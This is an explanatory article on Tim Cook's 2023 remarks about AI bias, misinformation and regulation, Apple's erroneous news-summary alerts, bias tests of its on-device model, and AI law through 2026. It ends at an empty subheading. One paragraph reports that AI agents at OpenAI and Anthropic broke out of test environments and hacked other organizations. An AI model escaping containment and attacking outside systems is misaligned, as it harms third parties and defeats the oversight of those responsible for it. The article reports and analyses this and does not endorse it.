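# Tim Cook's 2023 interviews on AI bias, misinformation and the need for guardrails

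## What Cook was asked in 2023 and what he answered

In 2023 Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, gave a few short public answers about generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound on request. The best known came on 6 June, when he told co-anchor Robin Roberts on ABC's *Good Morning America* that he used ChatGPT and worried about bias and misinformation. He also said that AI needed government regulation and that companies had to regulate themselves. His other remarks that year were mostly to financial analysts and business reporters, and were almost entirely about Apple's products and research.

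### The months before the interview

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*). It runs on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The model responds to a question with a likely continuation, which is often a useful answer and sometimes a false one. ChatGPT gained 100 million monthly users in two months (Prakash, 2023, *Apple CEO Tim Cook is among the millions of users of ChatGPT*). In February 2023 Google introduced a rival called Bard, and Microsoft announced that OpenAI's technology would power its search engine Bing, while Apple had no comparable product to show.

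In March, Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and thousands of others called for a six-month halt to the development of the most advanced AI systems. On 30 May, a week before Cook's interview aired, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced what people now call the extinction statement, a single sentence urging the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 people had signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The names at the top of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include executives of Google and Microsoft, but nobody from Apple.

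Apple unveiled the Vision Pro, a $3,499 headset that lays apps and video over the wearer's surroundings, at its annual developer conference on Monday 5 June. By the count in Engadget's *Where was all the AI at WWDC?* (2023), speakers on stage said "machine learning" seven times and never said "artificial intelligence". But NBC Bay Area's *Apple's Practical Approach to A.I* (2023) pointed out that the iPhone's new autocorrect used a transformer language model, the same kind of program that underlies ChatGPT, only small enough to run on the phone. Apple preferred to describe the feature and say little about the method. Tim Cook was therefore going to face questions about AI when he went on television the next morning, whether or not he had planned to raise the subject.

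### The *Good Morning America* interview

Questions about AI take up roughly two minutes of the two clips ABC released that day. Good Morning America's *Tim Cook talks new Apple products and concerns about AI* (2023) runs for 6 minutes 9 seconds, and *Tim Cook says Apple Vision Pro will change how people engage* (2023) runs for 6 minutes 47 seconds. Most of the rest is about the headset, which Roberts had tried in a half-hour demonstration. MacTech (2023) reported that she also asked whether the headset would isolate people and why customers were waiting so long to withdraw money from Apple's savings account.

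Cook said that Apple already built AI into its products, but that "people don't necessarily think of it as A.I." Apple had made the same point in its keynote the day before, and Cook repeated it for the rest of the year.

Roberts then noted that Cook had said he wanted to be deliberate and thoughtful about AI, and asked what his concerns were. Cook first said that large language models had "great promise". But he said developers had to build and release them with care, because their power gave reason to fear "things like bias, things like misinformation, maybe worse in some cases." People in this field usually use "bias" to mean a system treating groups of people differently without good reason, and "misinformation" to mean false or misleading information. Cook gave no example of either, and he did not say what "worse" might be.

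Roberts reminded Cook that leaders in the field had just warned about AI and had even used the word "extinction". "Regulation is something that's needed in this space, I think guardrails are needed," he replied. He said the technology was so powerful that companies would "have to employ their own ethical decisions". He added that lawmakers would struggle to keep up with something moving so quickly, so it was "incumbent on companies, as well, to regulate themselves". He neither endorsed nor disputed the extinction statement, and he did not use the word himself.

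Cook was much more lighthearted when asked about ChatGPT. "Oh, of course I use it!" he said. He said he was excited about it and saw "some unique applications" for it, and that Apple was looking at it closely.

Printed reports of these answers omitted or changed parts of what Cook said. ABC's own report, *Apple CEO Tim Cook says Vision Pro is 'tomorrow's engineering, today'* (Zahn, 2023), opened with the headset and reached AI about halfway down. It quoted Cook on the need for regulation and on companies regulating themselves, but left out the sentence about guardrails, the remark about ethical decisions and the admission that he used ChatGPT. MacTech included the guardrails and the ethical decisions but dropped "as well" from the end of the quotation. Without those words, Cook seems to propose self-regulation because law will fail, whereas on air he asked for it in addition to law. Digital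 Trends' *Apple CEO says he uses ChatGPT, weeks after Apple banned it* (2023) ended the quotation before Cook mentioned self-regulation, and changed "of course I use it" to "Absolutely I use it".

None of these three accounts, nor Prakash's in *Fortune*, mentions that Cook was responding to a prompt about extinction when he called for regulation. Zahn and Prakash both describe the extinction statement, but as background to Cook's remarks, not as something Roberts had raised with him. The accounts therefore make Cook appear to propose regulation as the remedy for bias and misinformation, although he had finished discussing those when Roberts brought up extinction. His answer doesn't establish that he shared the signers' fear, but reading it as a call for rules about bias alone ignores the question he was answering.

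### ChatGPT at Apple

Cook's remark "Of course I use it" got attention partly because Apple had reportedly told its own staff not to. On 18 May, less than three weeks earlier, *The Wall Street Journal* had reported, citing an internal document and unnamed sources, that Apple was restricting employees' use of ChatGPT and other outside AI tools, including Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Reuters also carried the story, and its text appears in Inquirer Technology's *Apple restricts use of OpenAI’s ChatGPT for employees* (2023). Apple did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

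Apple's reported reason for restricting employees' use of ChatGPT was the risk of leaking confidential data. Gordon (2023) reported in *Apple clamps down on employees using ChatGPT* that OpenAI said it trained its models on what people typed into ChatGPT and warned them against entering anything sensitive. Korean media had reported in March that a Samsung engineer pasted confidential source code into the chatbot to get help with a faulty database, and Samsung temporarily banned its use in May. Amazon had warned its staff in January, and JPMorgan and Bank of America had reportedly barred theirs from using it. By then, OpenAI had added a mode that kept conversations only temporarily, to check for abuse.

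Apple's rule conflicts less with Cook's answer than Digital Trends suggested when it called the rule a ban. Gordon wrote of "some workers", not the whole company. A rule against leaking secrets restricts what employees type into another firm's service and is not a judgment of the service's quality. Cook did not tell Roberts what he used ChatGPT for, but a chief executive can ask it to explain a news story without disclosing secrets such as next year's product plans. Apple's customers could download OpenAI's new ChatGPT app for the iPhone in the same week that the restriction became public.

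Oddly, Cook did not mention leakage when Roberts asked for his concerns, though it was the one danger of generative AI that Apple had reportedly already acted on.

### His other remarks that year

Cook's answers in the television interview are unusual compared with his others from 2023. The table covers his press interviews and his earnings calls, in which Apple's executives take questions from financial analysts after each quarter's results.

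| Date (2023) | Occasion | On risk | On regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Earnings call | Unspecified "issues that need to be sorted" | Nothing |
| 6 June | *Good Morning America* | Bias, misinformation, "maybe worse" | Needed, along with self-regulation |
| 3 August | Earnings call | Only the word "responsibly" | Nothing |
| 3 August | Reuters interview | Only the word "responsibly" | Nothing in the published quotations |
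| 3 August | CNBC interview | Nothing in the published quotations | Nothing in the published quotations |
| Late September | PA news agency interview | Nothing in the published quotations | Nothing in the published quotations |
| 2 November | Earnings call | Only "responsibly", in the published quotations | Nothing in the published quotations |

Cook's answers depended largely on who was asking. Analysts wanted to know what AI would do for Apple's sales, and Cook talked about products. The exception is the May call, which Snell (2023) transcribed in *This is Tim*. Shannon Cross of Credit Suisse asked an open question about generative AI, and Cook raised the problems unprompted. He said it was important to be "deliberate and thoughtful" (the phrase that Roberts would put to him a month later) and that there were "a number of issues that need to be sorted", as people were saying in many places,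 but he did not name any. He called the potential "very interesting" and moved on to features that already used AI, citing fall detection and electrocardiograms on the Apple Watch and car crash detection on Apple's devices.

By August, Cook was talking about Apple's research instead of the issues with AI. Nellis (2023), in *Apple sees sales slump continuing, shares drop 2% despite beating sales expectations*, quoted him telling Reuters that Apple had worked on AI "including generative AI, for years". He used nearly the same words with CNBC, and The Independent read them as a reply to the suggestion that Apple had not yet put the technology into its products. 9to5Mac (2023) noted that Cook had until then shied away from discussing generative AI specifically and had spoken about AI in general.

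He also told Reuters that Apple was "investing a lot" and that this showed in its spending on research and development. The figure attached to this remark, $22.61 billion, covers nine months, although 9to5Mac gave it as the spending of a single quarter. Apple's *FY23 Q3 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2023) list $22.608 billion for the three quarters to 1 July 2023, up 16% from $19.490 billion a year earlier, and $7.442 billion for the latest quarter alone.

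That quarter's figures are awkward for Cook's argument because research spending was only 9.5% higher than a year before. On the earnings call the same day, transcribed by Six Colors (2023), Erik Woodring of Morgan Stanley remarked that growth had not been under 10% since early 2007. Luca Maestri, then Apple's finance chief, replied that the company had deliberately slowed its spending and hiring, though research spending was still growing faster than other costs. Growth slowed further the following quarter, to about 8%, based on Apple's *FY23 Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2023). Generative AI may well have taken a rising share of the budget, as Cook implied, but the accounts can't confirm it because they combine all research and development, including work on the Vision Pro, into one figure.

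AI came up only near the end of the August call, when Sidney Ho of Deutsche Bank said that Apple did not talk about it much. Cook replied that AI and machine learning were "integral to virtually every product that we build" and that Apple would continue "responsibly advancing" its products with them. *Tim Cook answers critics* (Hetzner, 2023) cites MarketWatch's count of six references to AI on the call, all in that exchange, compared with 73 on Microsoft's call and 90 on Alphabet's.

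In late September the PA news agency asked Cook about AI and jobs in Britain. He said Apple was hiring in the field and expected its investment there to increase. He added that AI was "literally everywhere on our products" and that Apple was also researching generative AI. The BBC's *Apple to buck layoff trend by hiring UK AI staff* also discussed lawsuits by authors over the use of their books as training material, but did not quote Cook on the subject.

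On the November call, Cook repeated his August answer almost word for word. Jones (2023), in *Tim Cook keeps giving the same answer about Apple’s generative AI plans*, compared the two and found that the only real change was from "investing" to "investing quite a bit". Cook again promised to proceed "responsibly" and declined to give details. Regulation came up again that month when Cook appeared on the singer Dua Lipa's podcast.

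## The risks he named: bias, misinformation and "maybe worse"

Cook did not tell Roberts how AI would cause bias or misinformation. Both problems result from how developers build language models, and both have since appeared in Apple's software.

### How a model comes to produce biased text

A language model picks up bias first from its training text. Apple's models are trained on web pages and licensed material, according to the *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training software then applies a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The software adjusts the model's parameters,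 the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the average penalty.

A model gets a low penalty by reproducing the patterns in its training text, including the unfair ones. If writers refer to nurses as "she" nine times in ten, a well-trained model will give "she" a probability of about 0.9 in a sentence about a nurse. The bias can grow when people use the model. Many programs pick the most probable word every time, or nearly so, and "she" goes from nine times in ten in the training text to ten in ten in the output.

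Developers usually then pay people to compare the model's responses and train it further toward the ones those people prefer. This removes a lot of crude prejudice, because raters notice slurs and insults. They are less likely to notice a summary that turns "the surgeon" into "he", especially if they would also have assumed the surgeon was a man. They may also prefer a short, confident sentence to a clumsier one that keeps a doubt expressed in the original text.

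Testing can catch some of the remaining bias, but only if testers look for it. A model can have high average accuracy even if its errors fall mostly on one group of people. To check, testers have to give the model the same text several times, changing only the group mentioned, and compare the results.

### False text, by accident or on purpose

The same penalty helps explain why models produce false statements, called hallucinations. It depends on how probable the model made the next word, not on whether the sentence is true. True sentences are often the most probable, so a good model is often right, but a false sentence that resembles many true ones can also be very probable. Developers can reduce the errors by giving the model documents to work from, but it can still make mistakes when it writes new sentences about them.

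People can also spread misinformation with a model that works as intended. Someone who wants fifty fake eyewitness accounts of a riot needs a model that writes well and follows instructions. Making the model more accurate would not help prevent this, and might make the fakes more convincing.

Cook did not say which of the two he meant. Zahn wrote that Cook wanted regulation to guard against "potential abuses", which suggests deliberate misuse, but those were the reporter's words. Cook spoke of care in "the development and the deployment" of the models, which could apply to either. He was clearer on Dua Lipa's podcast that autumn. In the extract her media company published, Service95's *We Ask Tim Cook* (2023), he said Apple thought deeply about how people would use its products, and that "if they can be used for nefarious reasons, we don't go down those paths."

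Taken literally, that rule would exclude almost any tool that generates text or pictures. Apple's *iOS 27 Release Notes*, posted by iClarified (2026), list a feature that drafts messages from scratch and another that makes photorealistic images. Cook presumably meant that Apple avoids products with an obvious harmful use, or limits what they can do. Either policy would be reasonable, but much weaker than the one he described.

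### The false news alerts

Before Apple's generative AI reached the public, Cook acknowledged that it could make accidental errors. He gave an interview to *The Washington Post* on 11 June 2024, the day after Apple announced these features under the brand Apple Intelligence. Rappler's *Tim Cook says Apple Intelligence not completely spared from AI hallucinations* reported that the newspaper asked how confident he was that the system would not hallucinate. He said he expected very high quality, but "in all honesty that's short of 100 percent", as quoted in TechRadar's *'I would never claim that it's 100%'*. He also said that Apple had done everything it knew how to do.

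The errors that followed came from a feature that summarizes a user's missed alerts in a single notification. It reached British iPhones in December 2024. Within days, some users saw a notification under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The other two items in the notification, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate, which must have made the false one more believable. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment.

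In November, the feature had sent a similar notification that reduced a *New York Times* story to "Netanyahu arrested". The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister, but nobody had arrested him. A journalist at the investigative site ProPublica drew attention to a screenshot of the notification, which the BBC could not independently verify.

Two more false alerts appeared on Friday 3 January 2025. According to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, one announced that Littler had won the PDC World Championship. He had won his semi-final the night before but had not yet played the final. The other alert read "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish, and the story behind the alert was apparently about Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player.

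In these cases the model was given accurate reporting, so a lack of information can't explain the errors. It more likely replaced an unusual detail with a more common pattern. Far more tennis articles mention Nadal than mention Reis da Silva, and headlines about a player winning a championship are more common than headlines about a player reaching the final. The model's small size may have made this worse. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, understood the summaries to come from Apple's own three-billion-parameter model, which is small enough to run on the phone.

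Apple first promised, in early January, to release an update within weeks that would label the role of AI in the summaries more clearly, as Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* (2025) reported. Critics said this did not go far enough. After another error, in a summary of *Washington Post* content, Apple switched the feature off for all news and entertainment apps, starting with that month's test versions of its software. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called this a rare U-turn. Summaries for other apps continued but now appeared in italics.

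The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. Apple could hardly meet that condition, given what Cook had told the *Post*. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute said in January 2025 that firms had no systematic way, apart from human oversight, to guarantee that a model would never hallucinate. Willison also wanted a person to review summarized headlines. But human review does not fit this feature well, because each phone summarizes its owner's mix of alerts. Most summaries are therefore probably unique, and no editor could read them before they appeared.

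Apple brought news summaries back in iOS 26, in the autumn of 2025. The option to turn them on carried a warning in red text, which AppleInsider had found in a test version: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." Apple also added a footer to each summarized news alert saying that Apple Intelligence had written the summary. These changes made readers responsible for checking the summaries, which save little time if readers have to compare them with the originals.

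There is little evidence on whether accuracy improved. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reports previously noticing about one wrong summary a week but recalling none since the feature returned. TechRadar's *I've disabled this iOS 26 Apple Intelligence feature* describes notification summaries as still not ready. When the BBC covered the errors, Apple had not disclosed how many complaints it had received, so the known cases show that errors occurred but not how often. In its iOS 27 notes in September 2026, Apple listed new summaries of alerts from home accessories but no change to news summaries.

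### Testing Apple's summaries for bias

Switching off news summaries did not affect summaries of private messages and emails. The non-profit AI Forensics tested the model behind them for bias and published its results in February 2026. Its researchers built an app on Apple's Foundation Models framework, which gives outside developers direct access to the on-device model at the core of Apple Intelligence (Apple, 2025).

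For the test on ethnicity, the researchers wrote 200 fictional news stories in four versions each, changing the main character's stated ethnicity. The model summarized every version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports that the summaries mentioned the character's ethnicity 53% of the time for white characters, 64% for Black, 86% for Hispanic and 89% for Asian. It is hard to defend mentioning some ethnicities more often than others, even if people can disagree about whether a short summary should mention ethnicity at all.

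A larger test used more than 70,000 short texts, each about two people in different professions, with a pronoun that could refer to either. A faithful summary would keep the pronoun ambiguous. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that 77% of the summaries assigned the pronoun to one of the two people, and 67% of those assignments followed gender stereotypes, such as making the nurse "she" and the surgeon "he".

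The summaries counted in the 77% are inaccurate because they state something that the original did not. The 67% indicates bias, since a model that assigned pronouns by coin toss would match the stereotype about half the time. Multiplying the two percentages shows that about 52% of all the summaries contained an invented detail that fitted a stereotype, and about 25% contained one that went against it. Cook listed bias and misinformation as separate worries, but here a single sentence is often an example of both. The Decoder adds that the model's choices almost perfectly matched the actual share of women in each profession in the United States. A system trained to reproduce patterns in text would be expected to do this, but the result is still wrong about the particular nurse or surgeon in the message.

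The most disturbing examples come from a smaller test of 900 ambiguous texts about other characteristics, including religion, disability and sexual orientation. The model invented an association in 15% of cases, and 72% of those followed a stereotype. One text said that one of two clients had tested positive, but not which one. The summary assigned the result to the gay client. The model also linked a Syrian student to terrorism without any basis in the original text.

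The researchers gave the same texts to Gemma3-1B, a Google model a third of the size, which invented associations in only 6% of cases. So the limits of a model that has to fit on a phone can't explain the whole problem. Of Gemma's inventions, 59% matched a stereotype. The difference between the models on this measure is less certain, because 6% of 900 texts is only 54 cases.

None of these figures measures how often summaries on real phones are biased. AI Forensics acknowledged that it had designed its texts to probe for bias and that real messages may differ. AppleInsider considered the ambiguous pronouns the study's biggest flaw, since ordinary messages may contain few of them. That is a good reason not to treat 77% as an everyday error rate, but it applies less to the ethnicity test, where the stories stated the ethnicity outright. The results also describe an older model. *Large-Model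 AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple has since developed a third generation of its models in collaboration with Google.

### "Maybe worse in some cases"

Cook added "maybe worse in some cases" before Roberts mentioned extinction, so he already had some graver danger in mind. He could have been thinking of fraud, cyberattacks or the end of humanity. When Roberts brought up the extinction statement, Cook talked about regulation.

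Cook's answer could easily be called evasive. As head of the world's most valuable company, he neither accepted nor rejected a warning about human survival, and the dangers he had raised himself were much milder. He also left part of the job of setting guardrails to companies with products to sell, though he wanted government rules as well.

A more charitable reading is that Cook responded naturally to what Roberts said. She described the warning but did not ask whether he believed it, so he said what he thought people should do about it. The signers had asked for the risk to become a global priority, and regulation is one obvious way to act on that. Apple also had no chatbot of its own in June 2023, and Cook may have felt that he had little to add on the odds of extinction. He also did not call the fear exaggerated, as he could have if he had wanted only to protect Apple's business.

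On the podcast, Lipa pressed him much harder. The episode came out in November, but they probably recorded it in late September, because Cook mentioned watches that Apple had shipped a week earlier. According to an unofficial transcript, A Letter Day's *Letter #147*, Cook said that generative AI could help diagnose illness but could also "do not good things". Lipa cut in to say that those were the things that worried her. She spoke of a threat to humanity and demanded, "tell me AI isn't gonna destroy the world!" Cook said "Yeah", but instead of reassuring her, he said that generative AI needed "some rules of the road, some regulation".

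Lipa asked whether governments were still able to regulate AI, and Cook said they were catching up. She said the result might be "a bit catastrophic" if AI "goes rogue" and nobody can stop it. Cook replied, "Yes. Yeah, we absolutely need it." By "it" he must have meant regulation. The "Yes" may have been agreement that an uncontrolled AI could be catastrophic, or just politeness before he returned to his point. Service95's published extract stops right before this exchange, so anyone who only read the extract missed the closest Cook came in these interviews to accepting that AI might escape human control.

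I would not conclude much from one "Yes". A little later in the same conversation, Cook said that whether technology is good or bad is "in the hands of the creator", which is hard to reconcile with a system its creators can no longer control. But when Roberts and Lipa each raised the destruction of humanity, he treated it both times as a reason for regulation, without saying how likely he thought it was.

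## The remedy: regulation and companies regulating themselves

Cook's answer to Roberts contained a short argument. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Large language models are powerful enough to do serious harm.
2. A technology that powerful needs regulation.
3. The technology changes faster than lawmakers can write rules for it.
4. So companies must regulate themselves as well.

The conclusion adds companies' own rules to the law and does not put them in its place.

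### Does slow law justify self-regulation?

If the law is slow, no specific rules will cover a new system for some time. Developers are the obvious people who should be careful during that period, but they won't necessarily be. A developer pays for testing its model, while other people bear much of the harm if it skips the tests. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

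Gary Marcus, a professor and critic of the AI industry, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, three weeks before Cook's interview, that the big companies' plan came down to "trust us". He asked why anyone should when so much money was at stake, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. His example was OpenAI, which he said had started out promising to benefit humanity without needing to make a financial return, but seven years later was largely beholden to Microsoft. He thought competition with the two companies had pushed Google's parent company to rush out products.

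Cook had made a similar objection himself at a *TIME* event in April 2019. MacRumors' *Apple CEO Tim Cook Discusses Tech Regulation, Privacy, Education, Health, and More* paraphrases him as saying that he had come to favor regulation, somewhat to his own surprise, because he had not seen technology companies set basic limits and then refuse to cross them, and he saw no other path. In 2023 he was asking companies to do what he had said they had failed to do, and he gave no reason to expect better of them this time.

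The best reply on Cook's behalf is that developers know their systems better than anyone else and can act first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the same Senate hearing that his company had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 after training it, and that the model refused requests for violent content or content encouraging self-harm. OpenAI did this without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. Regulators would also have trouble knowing what to test for. In *Governing AI*, a policy blueprint published on 25 May, Microsoft's president admitted that developers had sometimes discovered the limits of a model's abilities only by releasing it to users under controlled conditions (Smith, 2023).

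This is a good reason to give developers the first responsibility, but a poor reason to let them judge their own work. Smith praised the standards American developers had set for themselves but warned against relying on "good judgment and self-restraint alone", because some developers would mean harm and others would underestimate the danger. Marcus proposed a review like the one for new medicines. The developer would have to use its knowledge of the model to argue that the benefits outweighed the harms, and outside scientists would check the argument before release, so the review would not rely on the developer's goodwill.

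Apple's experience suggests that self-regulation works better when failures are public. The company switched off its news summaries about a month after the BBC first complained, but kept summarizing private messages, where a biased summary doesn't embarrass the company because hardly anyone but the recipient sees it.

Cook's third step is also only partly true. Congress is slow, but many existing laws apply to new technology without being rewritten. Smith gave the example of a bank, which may not discriminate by race or gender when it grants mortgages, whether a person or a model makes the decision. He wrote that nobody was proposing to let a defendant plead "but Your Honor, a machine made me do it." Existing law already covers some of what Cook may have meant by bias. It covers less misinformation, because a lot of false speech is legal.

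Where new rules are necessary, Congress could have an agency write some of them. Senator Lindsey Graham suggested one "more nimble and smarter than Congress". An agency can revise a technical standard without waiting for a new statute. Slow legislation is therefore at least as good a reason to set up an agency as to ask companies to regulate themselves, but Cook mentioned only self-regulation.

### What he told Dua Lipa

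Cook sounded more hopeful about governments on Lipa's podcast, released on 17 November 2023, than he had in June. He said that most governments were "a little behind the curve" but that the United States, Britain, the EU and several Asian countries were catching up quickly. He expected "some AI regulation in the next 12-18 months". He said Apple was trying to help but did not explain how.

Cook did not repeat his call for companies in general to regulate themselves. The closest he came was saying that Apple avoided products with "nefarious" uses. If governments really were catching up, companies had less need to regulate themselves, and his June argument was weaker.

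Service95, Lipa's company, published an extract that made Cook's position look broader and firmer than it was. In the full transcript from A Letter a Day, he asks for regulation of "this new form of AI, generative AI", and says he is "pretty confident" it will come. In the extract, he asks for regulation of AI in general and says he is "confident" it will come.

Cook also told Lipa that Apple was "one of the first ones that say this is needed", a claim that is hard to defend. Altman had asked for a licensing system at a Senate hearing three weeks before Cook's television interview. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM said her company had called for AI regulation "for years", as The Decoder's *AI critic Marcus and OpenAI's Altman push for regulation* reported. Microsoft had published its blueprint 12 days before Cook's interview. Even Zahn, writing for the network that interviewed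 Cook, described him as joining "a chorus of industry leaders". On Apple's earnings call in early May, Cook had mentioned unresolved "issues" with AI but not regulation.

Cook was answering a question about AI, and had just specified generative AI. He could fairly have said that he was early to call for regulation of technology companies in general, since he had been asking for a privacy law since 2018.

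### How specific the proposal was

At the Senate hearing, John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day", and told Marcus he wanted "specificity". A specific proposal for regulation should answer at least six questions. The table applies them to Cook's remarks on AI, Altman's testimony, Microsoft's blueprint and Cook's earlier proposals on privacy.

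| Question | Cook on AI, 2023 | Altman, May 2023 | Microsoft, May 2023 | Cook on privacy, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who regulates? | Governments, and companies themselves | A new US agency | A new agency for the most capable models; existing ones for uses of AI | Congress and the Federal Trade Commission |
| Which systems or companies? | Generative AI | The most capable models | The most capable models and their data centers; AI that controls critical infrastructure | Companies that hold personal data, especially data brokers |
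| What duties? | None named | Licenses, safety tests, independent audits | Licenses, notice of large training runs, risk assessments, testing, monitoring | Collect less data, disclose it, secure it, let people delete it; brokers must register |
| What threshold? | None | Computing power or, preferably, capabilities; no figure | Computing power first, capabilities later; no figure | None needed: all brokers |
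| What penalty? | None | Loss of the license | None named beyond the need for a license | None |
| By when? | No deadline | No deadline | No deadline | No deadline |

In his remarks on AI, Cook answered the first two questions loosely and the other four not at all. Nobody else set a deadline, and neither Altman nor Smith put a number on the threshold, although both explained the choice well. Computing power is easy to measure, but as algorithms improve, developers can get the same abilities from less of it. A threshold based on what a model can do would last longer, but someone would first have to decide which abilities count and how to test for them.

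It's somewhat unfair to compare a television answer with a long policy paper or a Senate hearing. Altman also gave some details only under pressure. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities should require a license, Altman said he would rather follow up later. After Ossoff insisted, he named manipulating people's behavior or beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. Neither Roberts nor Lipa seems to have asked Cook which rules he wanted.

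His privacy proposals are therefore a better test, because he chose the subject and the occasion. In a speech to privacy regulators in Brussels in October 2018, he set out four principles for a privacy law. People should have the right to have companies collect as little of their data as possible; to know what is collected and why; to see, correct and delete it; and to have it kept secure. *You Deserve Privacy Online. Here’s How You Could Actually Get It* (Cook, 2019), an article for *TIME*, repeated these principles and added a plan for data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information. The Federal Trade Commission would make every broker register with a clearinghouse, so that consumers could trace sales of their data and have it deleted on demand.

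The article is under 600 words, so a lack of time can't fully explain why Cook never said anything comparable about AI. He may have had less to say, since he had worked on privacy for years, whereas ChatGPT was six months old when Roberts interviewed him. Commercial interest may also explain the difference. CJR's *Tim Cook doth protest too much about privacy* (2019) pointed out that his privacy message was implicitly aimed at companies such as Facebook. Apple makes most of its money from devices and services, so a register of data brokers would have affected it little. Detailed rules on generative AI might have applied to products that Apple was still developing.

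Cook's proposals also differed in who should make up for the limits of the law. In the *TIME* article, he wrote that "laws alone aren't enough" and proposed giving consumers tools to enforce their rights. In 2023 he again thought that law would not be enough, but he looked to companies to regulate themselves. A legal right to delete data lets consumers act against a company that would rather keep the data, a power that self-regulation does not give them.

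Altman and Smith also had a commercial interest in licensing, since a demanding license could keep smaller competitors out of the market. Both tried to answer this concern. Altman wanted lighter requirements for small companies, researchers and open-source models, and Smith wrote that a licensed data center need not belong to a large company such as Microsoft. IBM's Montgomery opposed a new agency and preferred that existing regulators set rules for particular uses of AI.

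Executives who made specific proposals did not stand by them for long either. Altman and Smith returned to the Senate in May 2025 and urged a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025). Fortune (2025) called Altman's new testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance, though it acknowledged that this hearing had a different focus. Cook's position has aged better, partly because it committed him to so little.

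### The 12-to-18-month forecast

Cook was right that there would be "some AI regulation" within 18 months. The podcast was probably recorded in late September 2023, so that period would have ended in late March 2025. The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its first rules, including bans on practices that the EU considers unacceptably risky, took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

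It was a safe prediction, though, because the European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021 and senators were already discussing it with Montgomery in May 2023. The forecast looks less accurate for generative AI, the kind Cook had said needed rules. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, did not apply until 2 August 2025, about 22 months after the recording.

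In the United States, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023, before the podcast was released. It required developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold of the kind Altman had called the easiest to set. Congress did not turn the requirement into law, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within Cook's 18 months.

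According to MacRumors, Cook said in 2019 that progress on technology regulation would start in Europe and might eventually reach the United States. He said American businesses tended to treat all regulation as bad, and that he was probably part of that problem.

### The law in late 2026

The EU can now enforce much of its AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, examine the models and order changes. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

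Other parts are late, which supports Cook's view that law has trouble keeping up. The rules for "high-risk" AI systems were due to apply in August 2026, but Cooley explains that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready. Amendments the EU published in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendments make it easier to process personal data to detect bias, which matters because developers often can't tell whether a system treats ethnic groups differently without knowing who belongs to which group.

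The Commission may soon test its new powers on OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for information in October and could open formal investigations in December or January. But the AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during testing. If it doesn't, the law has the kind of gap Cook described, and the companies' own precautions did not fill it.

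The United States still relies mainly on executive action. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could access the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now licenses models in practice. Altman had asked for licenses in 2023, but from an agency with safety standards and independent audits.

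## How Apple has regulated its own AI since 2023

A year after Cook told Roberts that companies had to regulate themselves, Apple published the rules it had set for its own generative AI. Apple (2024) announced four "Responsible AI principles" together with Apple Intelligence in June:

1. Give users intelligent tools for specific needs, and respect how they choose to use them.
2. Represent users around the world authentically, and avoid perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases.
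3. Design with care, looking at every stage for ways the tools could be misused or do harm.
4. Protect privacy, and don't train models on users' private data.

The second principle directly addresses Cook's worry about bias. None of the four mentions false information, the other danger he named, although the third is broad enough to include it.

The first and third principles can conflict because some people use tools to do harm. Apple decides such cases one feature at a time. In a technical report the following month, Apple explained that a feature that works as a tool can be more permissive, while one that might produce content the user didn't ask for needs tighter limits. For instance, a summary of a threatening message has to mention the threat to be useful. Apple always blocks illegal content and treats self-harm with special care.

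### From training data to guardrails

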